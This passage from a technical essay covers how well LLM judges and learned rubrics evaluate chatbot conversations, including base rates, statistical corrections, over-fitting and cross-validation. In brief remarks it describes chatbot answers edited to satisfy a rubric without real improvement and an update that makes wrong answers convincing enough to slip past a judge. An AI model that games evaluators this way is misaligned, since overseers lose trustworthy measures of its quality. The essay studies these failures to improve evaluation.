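Smaller judges seemed to benefit from separate calls on the biology answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, and error fell slightly for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini but rose slightly for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. However, there were only 48 answers, and separate calls were worse for all five models on the DNA-ordering tasks. All five models are also several generations old, and today's small models may handle a long list better.

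*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three newer language models with the whole rubric at once and with each criterion separately. Using the whole rubric at once cost 55% to 82% as much, and the paper's main conclusions about the judges were the same. The support company could therefore start with one call per conversation that returns a separate verdict on each criterion, which takes 200 calls for its 200 conversations instead of 600. It should fit the weights and threshold to verdicts in the format it will use later, since changing the format may change the judge's errors.

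### Scales and "cannot tell"

A scale preserves more detail than a yes-or-no answer, but the judge has to agree with people about where each level begins. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, human raters put 36% of their ratings of language learners' essays at level 4 or 5. None of the three language models put more than 4.2% of theirs there, and they matched the human rating only 14% to 30% of the time. On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and medical chatbots, the same models were right 70% to 80% of the time. These results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks are too different and an exact match is harder with more levels.

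A consistently strict judge is a serious problem if the company decides in advance that a good conversation must average at least 4, because almost none would pass. The company can largely avoid this by fitting the threshold to that judge's own scores.

The judge may also need an option for cases it cannot decide. If it has to check whether a chatbot invented a policy but doesn't have the company's policy document, a forced "no" would clear the chatbot without evidence. The default prompt in Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software allows this option only when the judge cannot determine whether the criterion holds. The judge must still give a verdict if it can make a reasonable inference or if the conversation doesn't meet the criterion.

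Ignoring the conversations a judge declines to rate can make it look better than it is. If a judge gets 80 of 90 verdicts right and declines 10 more conversations, its accuracy is 89% without those ten, but it judged only 80 of 100 conversations correctly. The company should report how often the judge declines and send those conversations to a person, as it might with conversations that score in RUBICON's uncertain band.

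### Repeated calls and graded examples

A judge can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 verdicts, it gave the same answer on 71. *PReMISE* ran DeepSeek-V3 five times on each of 500 preference pairs. With the paper's first rubric, at least one run disagreed with the majority on 26% of the pairs.

Taking a majority vote removes some of this variation. If a judge has an independent 80% chance of being right on each call, the majority of five calls will be right 94% of the time. But if it gets the same 20% of conversations wrong on every call, the majority will still be right only 80% of the time. Real judges make both kinds of error, and the second kind probably matters more for most judges. Pan and colleagues' majority vote over six wordings gained little, and combining different models didn't help much either.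 In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, a jury of judges was never significantly more accurate than its best member.

Graded examples in the prompt may help more with systematic misunderstandings, but they have had mixed results, helping on the chemistry exams and hurting on the Copilot conversations. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that human raters follow conventions missing from the written criteria, and suggest testing whether sample essays for each level would convey them. The examples should be real, because RAND's automatic prompt search used artificial ones and did poorly, and Dev and colleagues think over-fitting to them may be the reason. Any conversation used in the prompt must be removed from the held-out set.

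### Verdicts that depend on the rubric's wording

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the answer. It did better than chance on medical and research questions, with scores above 0.8 in some tests. They argue that the correct verdict should not be predictable from the rubric alone, so they take this result as a sign that the wording influences the judge.

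But some criteria are easier to meet than others. In the support example, criterion A holds in 110 of the 200 conversations, B in 100 and C in 30. Even if the judge were perfect, a program that always answered yes for A and B and no for C would predict 380 of the 600 verdicts correctly, or 63%, without reading any conversation. The classifier's success is therefore weak evidence of bias.

Their other experiment is more convincing. For each of about 500 medical conversations, a language model wrote one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge gave opposite verdicts, as it should have, in only 37.7% of the pairs. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion instead, the verdict changed as it should in 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. Some of the rewritten answers and criteria may not have had the intended meaning, although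 the researchers checked them. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current large models.

The method is useful for any judge, though. The support company could take 30 conversations with concrete steps, delete the steps and check whether the verdict on B changes. If the verdict usually stays the same, the judge is responding to something other than the steps.

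### Errors that judges share

Companies often use a second judge to check the first, which works only if the two make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer but no explanation. Decision models are much cheaper than a language model, as are the small classifiers that can imitate GPT-4's verdicts on Copilot conversations. Unlike those classifiers, decision models can apply a criterion they have not been trained on.

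The study covered 5,003 verdicts from seven benchmarks with human labels. One decision model, Jev, was significantly worse than a language model in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly better in 4. The three language models cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev when they checked one criterion at a time. A company with millions of conversations to evaluate would have good reason to try a decision model first.

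The models' errors were surprisingly similar. On the 84 rating-scale verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, the three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Some of these answers may not be wrong. Of the 72 confident errors by Jev that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. But the models also repeated errors where all the raters agreed. The same verdict from two judges is therefore much weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

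The overlap also limits a common way to save money, where a cheap judge handles the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a better judge. On most of the benchmarks, this matched the best language model for less than half its cost. But even with thresholds chosen on the test data, it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points when the second judge was one of these three language models. The cheap judge didn't pass on the cases it got confidently wrong, and the second judge would usually have made the same errors.

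### Rubrics that make a judge worse

A rubric can also lead a judge to a wrong choice it would not otherwise have made. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two small language models to choose the better of two answers, then gave them rubrics written by the untrained versions of the same models. Average accuracy across four benchmarks fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for the Tulu3-8B judge and rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for the Qwen3-8B judge.

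To see whether the quality of the rubric mattered, they had GPT-5 rate several rubrics for each pair of answers. They then compared results on 300 difficult pairs that each had at least one good and one poor rubric:

| Accuracy (%) | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random rubric | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Rubric that GPT-5 rated good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Rubric that GPT-5 rated poor | 39.6 | 49.3 |

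Poor rubrics lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for both judges. This drop probably overstates how well one could pick out a good rubric in practice, because GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on whether they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one. But it shows that the judges followed even misleading rubrics.

Kawabata and Sugawara train the judge to reject bad rubrics. For each preference pair, they generate 16 rubrics and measure how much each one moves the model towards or away from the correct answer. They use the most helpful and most misleading rubrics as training examples for both the rubric writer and the judge. When given a new conversation, the judge first decides whether a rubric is helpful and answers without it if not. This raised average accuracy to 58.3% for Tulu3-8B and 78.5% for Qwen3-8B.

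These rubrics were written separately for each pair, so a single rubric for all support conversations might behave differently. The company can check this by testing the judge on held-out conversations with and without the rubric.

### When bad conversations are rare

The support company built its rubric from equal numbers of good and bad conversations, while real traffic may contain far fewer bad ones. Suppose a rubric catches 90% of bad conversations and clears 90% of good ones, and 5% of new conversations are bad. Out of 1,000 conversations, 50 are bad, and the rubric flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 good ones. In total it flags 140 conversations (14%), and only 32% of those are bad.

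The same rubric gives very different results as the share of bad conversations, known as the base rate, changes:

| Bad conversations | Flagged conversations | Share of flagged that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |

A precision of 90% on a balanced test set therefore does not predict precision in normal use. The rubric can still be useful at a base rate of 5%, because someone who read the 140 flagged conversations would find 45 bad ones, compared with about 7 in 140 chosen at random.

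The company can also move the threshold. With the log-odds weights from the previous section, a conversation counts as good if its total is above 1.86, assuming half of all conversations are good. If 95% are good, the odds start at 19 to 1 instead of even, and the threshold falls by ln 19, or 2.94, to −1.08. Only a conversation with an invented policy and neither a solution nor concrete steps would then count as bad, because its total is −1.85. If the criteria are independent within each group, about 68% of the conversations the rubric flags are bad, but it flags only 12% of all bad conversations.

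The new threshold labels the most conversations correctly, but the company may want something else. If missing an angry customer is much worse than reading an extra conversation, the company should keep a stricter threshold and accept more false alarms.

### Correcting the estimate

A manager who sees 14% of conversations flagged might conclude that 14% of customers had a bad experience, almost three times the true figure. The company can correct this if it knows how often the judge is right about each group. Let $\pi$ be the true share of bad conversations, $q_1$ the share of bad ones that the rubric flags (its sensitivity) and $q_0$ the share of good ones that it clears (its specificity). The flagged share is

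$$p = q_1\pi + (1 - q_0)(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which its authors published in 1978 for medical tests:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.14 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.04}{0.80} = 0.05$$

The formula recovers the 5%, but it doesn't identify which of the 140 flagged conversations are bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. Its main advantage is that it still works when the share of bad conversations changes, as long as $q_1$ and $q_0$ stay the same.

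The company has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from labelled conversations, and Lee and colleagues show how to include that uncertainty in the result:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat{\pi})^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat{\pi}^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of new conversations, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled good and bad ones. With 10,000 new conversations and 100 labelled ones in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, so the true figure could be from 0% to 12%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from $q_0$. With 1,000 labelled good conversations instead of 100, the margin falls to 2.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few conversations of each kind first, then adding more of whichever kind reduces the margin most.

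Having people label a random sample of new conversations may be simpler than using the judge. If they labelled 200 and found that 5% were bad, the margin of error would be about 3 points, less than half that of the corrected estimate based on 100 labels per group. The correction is mainly worthwhile when the company already has many labels or can reuse the same error rates each week.

### When the correction fails

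The correction is unreliable when the judge is weak. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, the denominator of the formula. If a judge flags 60% of bad conversations and passes 50% of good ones, $J$ is 0.1, and a one-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the estimate. At $J = 0$, the judge is no better than guessing and the formula is undefined. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) explicitly requires the judge to flag truly bad cases more often than good ones, which is equivalent to $J > 0$.

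Even with a good judge, the estimated share of bad conversations can fall below zero. If the rubric flags 8% of conversations and $q_0$ is 0.90, the estimate is −2.5%. This could be chance, or the judge may now clear a larger share of good conversations than it did when the company measured $q_0$. Reporting the estimate as zero would hide this discrepancy.

When a judge flags nothing, the result is particularly hard to interpret, because there may be no failures or the judge may be missing the kind that occurs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a deployed AI agent that handled customer transactions. The paper concludes that people have to label some cases independently before anyone can bound the true failure rate.

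The most dangerous failure is a change in the judge's error rates, because it can't be detected from the flagged share. Suppose an update to the support chatbot makes its wrong answers more convincing. The share of bad conversations rises from 5% to 7%, but the judge now catches only half of them. It flags 12.8% of conversations, down from 14%. Correcting this figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 3.5% bad conversations, so the company would think the update had helped.

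Fiedler found a real case of this kind when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a $J$ of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 on those from Gemma 3. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was more accurate. In simulations with a weak judge and a large enough difference in $J$, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one.

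Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels on a sample of the new outputs and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the share of the sample that people labelled bad, $p_{\text{all}}$ and $p_{\text{sample}}$ are the shares that the judge flags overall and in the sample, and $\lambda$ controls how much the judge's flags affect the estimate. Suppose people find 6% of 200 random conversations bad, and the judge flags 16% of those 200 but 14% of all conversations. The sample probably has a slightly higher share of bad conversations than the full set. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the estimate falls from 6% to 5.4%.

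With a rubric that catches 90% of bad conversations and clears 90% of good ones, this adjustment reduces the margin of error only from about 3.0 to 2.6 points when 5% of conversations are bad. It also requires new human labels for each version of the chatbot, but the company no longer has to assume that the judge makes the same errors as before. The sample has to include conversations that the judge cleared, because people who read only the flagged ones cannot tell how many bad ones the judge missed.

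## When a rubric fits the examples and fails on new ones

A rubric can do worse than the company expects even if neither the chatbot nor the judge has changed, because it may fit accidents of the conversations it was built from. This is over-fitting. Its usual measure is the accuracy on those conversations minus the accuracy on new ones. A small gap is normal, but every step that uses the labels can widen it:

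| Step | How an accident gets in |
|---|---|
| Wording | A criterion mentions the 60-day refund rule, which occurs in one conversation |
| Number of candidates | Among 600 proposed criteria, some match the labels by luck |
| Selection | The company keeps the criteria that match best, including the lucky ones |
| Weights | A fault that occurs in two bad conversations and no good ones gets a large penalty |
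| Threshold | The cut-off suits the totals of these particular conversations |
| Repeated edits | Someone reads the mistakes on the held-out set and rewords a criterion to fix them |

The last one is easy to overlook because the held-out set looks the same after the edit. But once the company has used that set to improve the rubric, the set is partly training data.

### Two hundred useless criteria

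Suppose a language model proposes 200 criteria for the support chatbot, none of them related to what customers like, and each holds in about half of all conversations. The company checks them on its 100 good and 100 bad conversations and keeps every criterion whose difference between the groups is significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large only 5% of the time. On average it will keep 200 × 0.05 = 10 criteria. If the criteria are independent, the probability that it keeps none is about 1 in 30,000.

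A criterion passes if its gap is at least 14 points, for example if it holds in 57 good conversations and 43 bad ones. The criteria that pass have an average gap of about 17 points, and the largest gap among the 200 criteria is typically about 21. Suppose a rubric uses the ten that pass, and gives a conversation one point for meeting each criterion that was more common in good conversations and one point for not meeting each criterion that was more common in bad ones. It would label about 70% of the 200 conversations correctly, as many as criterion B ("gives concrete steps"), which does matter to customers. On new conversations, the useless rubric would be right 50% of the time.

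The apparent strength shrinks because each observed gap is a true gap plus some luck, and criteria with good luck are more likely to pass the test. On new conversations, the luck averages zero. The observed gaps of useful criteria shrink for the same reason. A criterion with a true gap of 10 points would pass the test only about 29% of the time, and when it did, its observed gap would average 18 points.

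The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of candidates. Each of the 200 criteria must then pass at the 0.025% level, which requires a gap of about 26 points for a criterion that holds half the time. All three criteria in the support example would pass, but many weaker criteria that are still useful wouldn't. A milder correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false finds among the criteria kept.

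Neither correction is enough if the language model saw the labels when it proposed the criteria, as it does in extraction. The proposed criteria then fit these conversations better than arbitrary criteria would, and more than ten useless ones may pass. Testing the criteria on 200 new conversations solves this, because only one useless criterion in 40 would again show a significant difference in the same direction.

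### Whether a short text can over-fit

One reason to worry less is that a rubric is only a page of text, applied by a model whose parameters stay fixed. It has no room to store 200 labels, as a neural network could. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, turned a version of this argument into a guarantee. They studied image classifiers that consist of a short description of each class, such as "This is a dog", and a fixed model that matches images to descriptions. With probability $1-\delta$,

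$$\text{error on new examples} \le \text{error on training examples} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $P$ is the probability that a language model gives the text. Short and ordinary texts have a higher $P$, so their guarantee is tighter. The argument has three premises. The team must fix the language model behind $P$ before looking at the data, the examples must be independent and come from the same source as the new ones, and the model that applies the text must not have been trained on them.

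On ImageNet, a large image collection, the formula guaranteed an error of at most 31.9% for hand-written descriptions, and the actual error was 25.6%. Akinwande and colleagues also replaced some labels in another collection with random ones. Training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, so their search could not find descriptions that fitted the noise.

The guarantee is much weaker for a rubric built from 200 conversations. For a 15-word criterion in which the language model assigned each word a probability of 1 in 20, the formula with $\delta = 0.05$ allows the error on new conversations to be 37 points higher than on the old ones. For a rubric of twenty such criteria, it allows more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing the twenty-criterion figure to 10 points would take about 46,000 conversations. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) similarly concludes,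 in general terms, that results carry over when the examples far outnumber the words in the prompt, but may not when the prompt is longer.

The main objection to the short-text argument is that even a short text can look too accurate if it was chosen from many. The best of the 200 useless criteria could be three words long and still look about ten points more accurate than it is. The formula covers a search through texts because it holds for every possible text at once. But it doesn't cover weights, a threshold or a choice between judges if the company fitted those to the same labels.

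Experiments with small training sets confirm that short texts can over-fit. When Akinwande and colleagues used only 20 images per class, the error rate of their descriptions rose from 2.0% on the training images to 13.8% on new ones in a collection with ten classes, and from 15.6% to 36.7% in one with a hundred. A conventional classifier trained on the same images made no training errors and had lower error rates on new images in both collections (3.8% and 19.8%). Its guarantee was still worthless, so a poor guarantee does not prove over-fitting.

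Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, came closer to a rubric. They used 150 to 300 labelled comments to search for a prompt that makes a language model recognise hate speech, and included the guarantee in the search objective. This produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a guaranteed error of at most 46.8% and an actual error of 11.2%. A search for accuracy alone produced a much longer question that listed race, religion and other characteristics. Its training error was the lowest, at 8.7%, but its error on new comments was 14.1%, the largest increase of any prompt they tried. The differences in test error between prompts could be due to chance.

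The damage can be far greater. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts optimised on 30 examples scored 34.0% on new questions, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports a milder effect across 17 optimised prompts for legal, mathematical and other tasks. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the examples used to choose the prompts and 5.2 points on new ones. These prompts are instructions for doing a task rather than grading one, so the figures don't show how much a typical rubric over-fits, but they do show that even a short text can over-fit.

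### Memorised answers and lucky choices

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied the cause of such a gap in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. A language model repeatedly rewrote the prompts of an AI agent that writes cited research reports. Each rewrite drew on three tasks from a training set of 24, and the best of seven versions was selected using a separate set of 24 validation tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the selected version gained 0.202 on the validation tasks but only 0.079 on 500 test tasks about other topics.

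Memorisation probably doesn't explain the gap between the validation and test gains, even though almost half of the winning prompts consisted of training questions with their answers. The validation tasks had no topics in common with the training tasks either, so the memorised answers could hardly have raised the validation score. They didn't seem to help much on the training questions, where the gain was 0.090, though 24 questions are too few to be sure. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gap came mostly from choosing the version that scored highest on a small set with an unreliable judge. The size of the gap varied a lot in two further runs, with validation and test gains of 0.290 and 0.130 in one and 0.147 and 0.112 in the other.

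A rubric can have both problems, and they need different remedies. A reader can find and delete a criterion about the 60-day rule, but can't tell just by reading that a sensible-looking criterion fit the examples by chance.

In one comparison from the same study, performance on new topics rose by 0.075 when the rewriting model received separate feedback on each aspect of a report, such as whether the cited page supported the claim. Performance fell by 0.021 when the model received only the total score. With two runs of each version, this is only suggestive, but specific feedback probably makes it easier to find a rule that applies beyond the original examples.

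### Real patterns that stay local

A criterion can be related to the labels in one set of conversations and useless in another. Suppose that most of the company's good conversations are about late parcels, which the chatbot handles well, and most of the bad ones are about billing. "Gives a tracking number" will then separate good from bad, both in these conversations and in further conversations from the same month. Because the correlation isn't due to chance, more data of the same kind will only make the criterion look more reliable. It will fail when the company uses the rubric for a chatbot that handles only billing.

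Length often behaves this way, and its effect on preferences reversed between two of Cao and colleagues' collections. *TextReg* (2026) describes the same problem in prompts that still do well on held-out examples from the original source but do worse on harder or slightly different tasks.

Wang and colleagues found that some of their 24 features for coding agents were linked to success less strongly in real use than on benchmarks. They compared how often an agent succeeded with and without each feature, using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons. On two programming benchmarks, failings such as an incomplete solution or too little testing were each associated with a success rate 15 to 21 percentage points lower. In real conversations with programmers, the effects were smaller and fewer were statistically significant. Most of the failings were still associated with lower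 success, so they are probably real faults whose importance depends on the setting. A programmer can ask for a missing test and then accept the code, which isn't possible on a benchmark.

The features nevertheless made a trained critic less dependent on one agent. When picking the best of four attempts, a critic trained only to predict success beat random choice by 7.0 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was 8.1 points worse than random with Claude Opus 4.5. A critic that also learned the 24 features beat random choice by 3.9 points with Sonnet and 2.6 points with Opus.

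*PReMISE* compares how often criteria apply to prompts from the collection they came from and to prompts from elsewhere. The criteria from its own method applied 7.5 points more often to prompts from their source collection, while those from Inverse Constitutional AI applied 4.6 points more often to prompts from elsewhere. *PReMISE* treats the first result as a strength because such criteria capture something particular to their source. That result is also a reason for caution for a company that wants to reuse its rubric on a different product.

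### Choosing what to hold out

The usual random split can expose lucky criteria but not local ones, because it puts the same customers, questions and products on both sides. To find local criteria, the company has to keep whole groups apart:

| Split | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Random | Lucky criteria, weights and thresholds |
| By user | Habits of particular customers, such as one who always writes "cheers" and always clicks thumbs-up |
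| By prompt | Criteria that contain the answer to one question |
| By date | Criteria that depend on an old policy, an old version of the chatbot or a seasonal topic |
| By product | Criteria tied to what customers ask about one product |

The best choice of test examples depends on where the company will use the rubric. If it wants to score next month's conversations, it should build the rubric from older ones and test it on the latest. If it wants to extend the rubric to a new product, it should leave out one product at a time and test the rubric on it.

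A split by group can also show that the company has less data than it thought. If 200 conversations come from 20 customers, a held-out fifth contains only four people, and one enthusiastic customer can change the result. If the rubric does worse after a split by date or product, it may have fitted details specific to the old conversations, or the new ones may be harder to judge. Building a second rubric from the new group helps to show which explanation is right. If the second rubric does clearly better on that group, the old criteria are the problem. SPUR's Copilot rubric, for example, did much worse on bookings than a rubric learned from bookings.

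### Nested cross-validation

If the company sets aside 40 of the 200 support conversations for testing and the rubric is right on 75% of them, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Cross-validation uses the data better because all 200 conversations contribute to the estimate. The company splits them into five parts of 40, builds a rubric from four parts and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until it has tested on each part once.

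Nested cross-validation adds a second loop inside the first for choosing settings such as the number of criteria or the penalty on large weights. The company chooses these by dividing the 160 building conversations again, without using the 40 test conversations. If it used the test conversations, it would choose the settings that happen to suit them.

Every step that uses labels, including extracting and selecting criteria, has to happen inside the cross-validation loop. A common mistake is to select criteria on all 200 conversations and cross-validate only the weights. The ten useless criteria from above, equally weighted, would then still score about 70% accuracy, because the selection used the test conversations. Selecting criteria inside the loop would give about 50%.

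If each of five rounds proposes 200 criteria and the judge checks each one on 160 conversations, selection alone takes 160,000 verdicts. The full procedure also produces five different rubrics, and the estimate is for the method that built them, not for any one rubric. The company would then build its final rubric from all 200 conversations. Criteria that appear in all five rounds are more likely to hold on new conversations, but any two rounds share three quarters of the conversations used to build their rubrics, so a criterion that fits by chance can also recur.

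### Wear on the held-out set

A held-out set becomes less reliable each time someone uses its results to make a decision. Suppose a rubric is right 75% of the time, and the company tries 20 equally accurate rewordings. On 100 held-out conversations, the best rewording could score about 83% by chance. That is an upper limit, since rewordings of the same rubric tend to make the same mistakes.

Small sets are especially misleading for such choices. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 8.34 points, or ten examples, on 120 held-out ones. An edit can also change many outcomes while barely changing the total. On 49 legal questions, Mitra and Mahmud found that a net change of one correct answer came from 13 changed outcomes with one model and 17 with another. A company that edits a criterion should therefore check which conversations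 are now judged differently, as well as the new accuracy.

The damage is greatest when held-out examples get into the feedback. Mitra and Mahmud deliberately included them and measured 95.3% accuracy, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them.

In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to consult a held-out set repeatedly. The analysts never see the held-out data. A program compares the result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times. In a simulation with random labels, ordinary reuse of the held-out set made a worthless classifier look more than 60% accurate, while their method correctly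 showed about 50%.

The method needs a held-out set large enough that the noise is small compared with the differences that matter. With 100 conversations, the noise would hide most real improvements. A small company is better off using one set for all its edits and another only once, then labelling new conversations for the next version.

### Improving an answer by one rubric and scoring it by another

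A held-out set tests whether a rubric agrees with labels on existing answers, but developers often want to know whether changing an answer to satisfy the rubric makes the answer better. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested this in October with 105 medical questions from HealthBench. For each question, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote an answer and three other models each wrote a rubric. The physicians' rubric served as the comparison.

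GPT-5.6 Terra then edited its answer as little as possible so that it met every criterion in one rubric, or violated every one. A judge scored the original and edited answers on the other rubric. For improvements, the measure is

$$Q^{+} = \frac{\text{criteria met after the edit} - \text{criteria met before}}{\text{criteria not met before}}$$

and for deliberate damage it is the net loss as a share of the criteria met before. If an answer met 7 of the physicians' 12 criteria and meets 8 after the edit, $Q^{+}$ is 1/5, or 20%.

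| Edit | Scored on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meet all generated criteria | Physicians' rubric | 11% gain with Opus 5's rubrics, no clear gain with the others |
| Meet all the physicians' criteria | Generated rubric | Clear gain only for Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |
| Violate all generated criteria | Physicians' rubric | 55–70% loss |
| Violate all the physicians' criteria | Generated rubric | 40–65% loss |

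Damage carried over from one rubric to the other, but improvement hardly did. All three models' rubrics scored middling on more familiar measures, such as the similarity of the criteria or the correlation between scores, which did not show this difference. The pattern held for answers written by most other models, but not for those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

Some of the difference arises because the edits shortened the answers. Answers edited to violate the generated criteria shrank to 42% of their original length on average, and deleting more than half of an answer would lower its score on almost any rubric. But the pattern remained when Skalnes and colleagues edited answers for one criterion at a time, which shortened them by only 8%. Editing an answer to meet a generated criterion it had failed left its score on the physicians' rubric unchanged for 82% to 87% of those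 criteria, compared with only 47% to 57% when an answer was edited to violate a criterion it had met.

The models wrote these rubrics from the questions alone, so the study doesn't measure over-fitting to labelled examples. It does suggest that the support company should trust a falling score more than a rising one. A falling score probably means the chatbot has become worse, but the score can rise just because the chatbot has got better at satisfying the rubric.

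### Learned rubrics in new domains

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest positive evidence for learned criteria. The researchers built a bank of criteria from about 36,600 preference pairs, paying special attention to pairs that the current criteria got wrong or only narrowly right. For a new prompt, a small trained model picks six criteria from the bank before the judge sees either answer, so the criteria can't contain the solution to that pair. On RubricBench, a set of hard comparisons from outside the training data, the same judge was right 59.0% of the time with rubrics it wrote itself, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with human-written ones.

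Sun and colleagues removed training pairs that overlapped with the test. The learned criteria fell furthest short of the human ones on safety, where they reached 83.8% and the human criteria reached 92.5%. Rare faults are hard to learn even from a collection about 180 times as large as the support company's.

*Auto-Rubric* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) used a much smaller set of pairs from general conversations, and its rubric helped less on other kinds of prompts. With one judge, the rubric raised accuracy on RM-Bench by 6.63 points for chat, 2.60 for mathematics and 2.05 for code. Accuracy barely changed (−0.07) on prompts that test whether a model answers safe requests.

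Other studies train a model to write a new rubric for each case, then test the model in an unfamiliar area. *GenRubric* (2026) reports that its trained models beat the untrained versions in professional domains that were not part of the training. In *EvoLM* (2026), a model trained on general tasks wrote criteria that matched expert judgement on health and research questions better than GPT-4.1's did. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) reports similar success with new users and a different category of Amazon reviews. In all three, the skill of writing criteria carried over. A company that copies a fixed list of criteria to another product can't expect the same result, because the list doesn't adapt to the new product.

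More varied examples seem to help. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to refine rubrics by comparing pairs of answers, then used the rubrics to train a medical chatbot. On HealthBench's physician-written criteria, the chatbot scored 0.300 when the rubrics came from the prompts alone and 0.291 when the model had compared one pair of fairly good answers. Comparing one pair of very good answers raised the score to 0.316, four pairs to 0.335, and four pairs from a wider range of models to 0.351. The support company may likewise gain more from labelling conversations about other products and from other months than from labelling more conversations like the 200 it already has.

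## When agreement with the labels proves little

New conversations reveal over-fitting because chance patterns in the old ones don't recur. But if the new labels contain the same mistakes as the rubric, the rubric will still match them. Suppose the support company has no customer ratings, so it uses one language model to label its conversations, propose the criteria and act as the judge. The model has no information about the company's policies, so it labels the conversation with the invented 60-day returns policy as good, writes the criterion "states the returns policy clearly" and judges that the conversation meets it. The rubric might match 95% of the labels on held-out conversations, and 95% on a thousand new ones that the model labels, while customers still get false answers.

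When a rubric and its test labels depend on each other or on a common source, their agreement is weak evidence that the rubric is good. Unlike over-fitting, this circularity can't be fixed by adding more examples unless their labels come from a different source.

A simple model shows why. Treat the rubric's score $R$ and the label $L$ as ratings, and let both depend on quality $Q$ and on a shared bias $B$, such as a preference for confident answers:

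$$R = aQ + bB + e_1, \qquad L = aQ + bB + e_2$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are separate random errors. If $Q$ and $B$ are unrelated, and $Q$, $B$, $R$ and $L$ all have a variance of 1, the rubric's correlation with the labels is $a^2 + b^2$, but its correlation with quality is only $a$. The same agreement can therefore mean very different things:

| $a^2$ (quality) | $b^2$ (shared bias) | Correlation with the labels | Correlation with quality |
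|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |

A larger held-out set measures the 0.80 more precisely, but it can't tell the company which row applies.

### The argument from agreement

Anyone who trusts a rubric because it matches held-out labels relies on four premises:

1. The rubric agrees with the labels on held-out conversations.
2. The agreement isn't luck, and nothing from the held-out set got into the rubric.
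3. The labels track quality.
4. The rubric and the labels have nothing else in common that would make them agree.

A properly kept held-out set is good evidence for the first two premises and no evidence for the other two.

The third premise fails when a criterion restates a label that measures something other than quality. For example, the criterion "The user was happy" will match customers' clicks on any number of new conversations, whether or not the chatbot's answers were true.

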